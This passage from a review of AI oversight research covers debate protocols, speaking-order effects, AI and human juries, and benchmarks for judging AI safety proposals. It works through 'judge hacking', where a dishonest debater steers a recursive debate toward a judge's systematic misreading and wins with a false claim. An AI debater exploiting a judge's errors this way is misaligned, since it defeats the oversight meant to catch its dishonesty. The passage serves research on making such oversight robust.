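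The largest difference was between speaking orders, which the researchers hadn't set out to test. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, and the truthful side went first in two of the four stories, so those two may have been easier. If the order effect is real, developers can cancel it by running each debate in both orders, which is harder to do for a weakness like a preference for long speeches.

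### Could a jury correct the judge's errors?

Even a rare error can be serious if a debater can steer towards it. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win.

For example, suppose that in the earlier debate about 1,024 numbers, the 700th number is 41 but the judge always misreads it as 48. Alice claims a total that is seven too high. At every step she puts the extra seven in the half that contains the 700th number, and Bob has to dispute that half because her figure for the other half is correct. After ten steps the judge looks up the number, reads 48 and sides with Alice. She wins this way every time, even though the judge reads 99.9% of the list correctly.

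Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries as a possible remedy. If most jurors read the 700th number correctly, they outvote any who don't. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three jurors is right 65% of the time, and a vote of seven is right 71% of the time. But on questions where a common bias leaves each juror only 40% likely to be right, voting lowers accuracy, to 29% with seven jurors. Adding jurors doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes on the same questions.

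Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. Human jurors did best when their votes were weighted by confidence, so that two jurors with a confidence of 40 lose to one with a confidence of 90. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while a simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62%.

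AI juries gained much less. Going from three jurors to seven made no significant difference under any procedure. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the jurors were different models with different personas, discussion raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The reason seems to be conformity. In juries of three identical models, jurors in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, and jurors in the majority 8% of the time. Correct jurors in the minority changed their answer more often than incorrect ones (25.8% against 17.7%), the opposite of what we would expect if truth were more persuasive. In the mixed juries, correct jurors in the minority changed their answer less often than incorrect ones (18.7% against 25.8%). Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered the accuracy of juries of identical models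 from 49.0% to 44.0%.

These results favour independent votes and varied jurors. Laddha and colleagues similarly found that small judges became less accurate in every set-up where they criticised and revised one another's verdicts. But Carro and colleagues didn't test voting among varied AI jurors, and their debaters defended fixed statements instead of searching for the jury's weak points. A jury's average accuracy also gives little information about the worst claim a debater could steer towards, which is what concerns Voudouris and colleagues.

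### Judging work without an answer key

Everything so far relies on tasks with known answers, but developers most want help with tasks whose answers aren't known. AI safety research is one example, because researchers often have to choose between proposals before anyone has tried them.

Models can be far too lenient with proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts with those of experts who read only the proposal. On one of its sets, LLaMA-3.3-70B with the standard prompt accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the rejection rate for unsound proposals to 55.6% but lowered the acceptance rate for sound ones to 74.4%. Youden's J rose from 0.05 to 0.30, so the model could distinguish sound from unsound proposals better than its results with the standard prompt suggested. Without expert labels, a developer would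 have struggled to know which prompt to use.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The labels took some work to produce:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote groups of proposals, each group answering the same research question.
2. Four researchers scored each group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
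3. Baig and colleagues kept the scores about which researchers felt strongly confident, and then only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed about 53% of the time. Discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%, and requiring a two-point difference raised it to 77% on the final 92 pairs. The estimate compares each label with scores from the other pair of researchers, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

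The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tasks. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

The test is small enough that even Fable 5's result could be luck, since a model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when comparing two proposals that answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

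There is also no independent evidence that the researchers are right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Agreement with the researchers is the best available standard, but a model that judged research better than they did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

If the labels in TASTE are sound, a critic would help little on this task today. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic classified answers better than the judge did. On TASTE, most AI models would be near chance in either role, and a human researcher would already do better than the best model. A critic could still point out something the researcher had overlooked. Baig and colleagues read transcripts of the researchers' discussions and found that some disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal.
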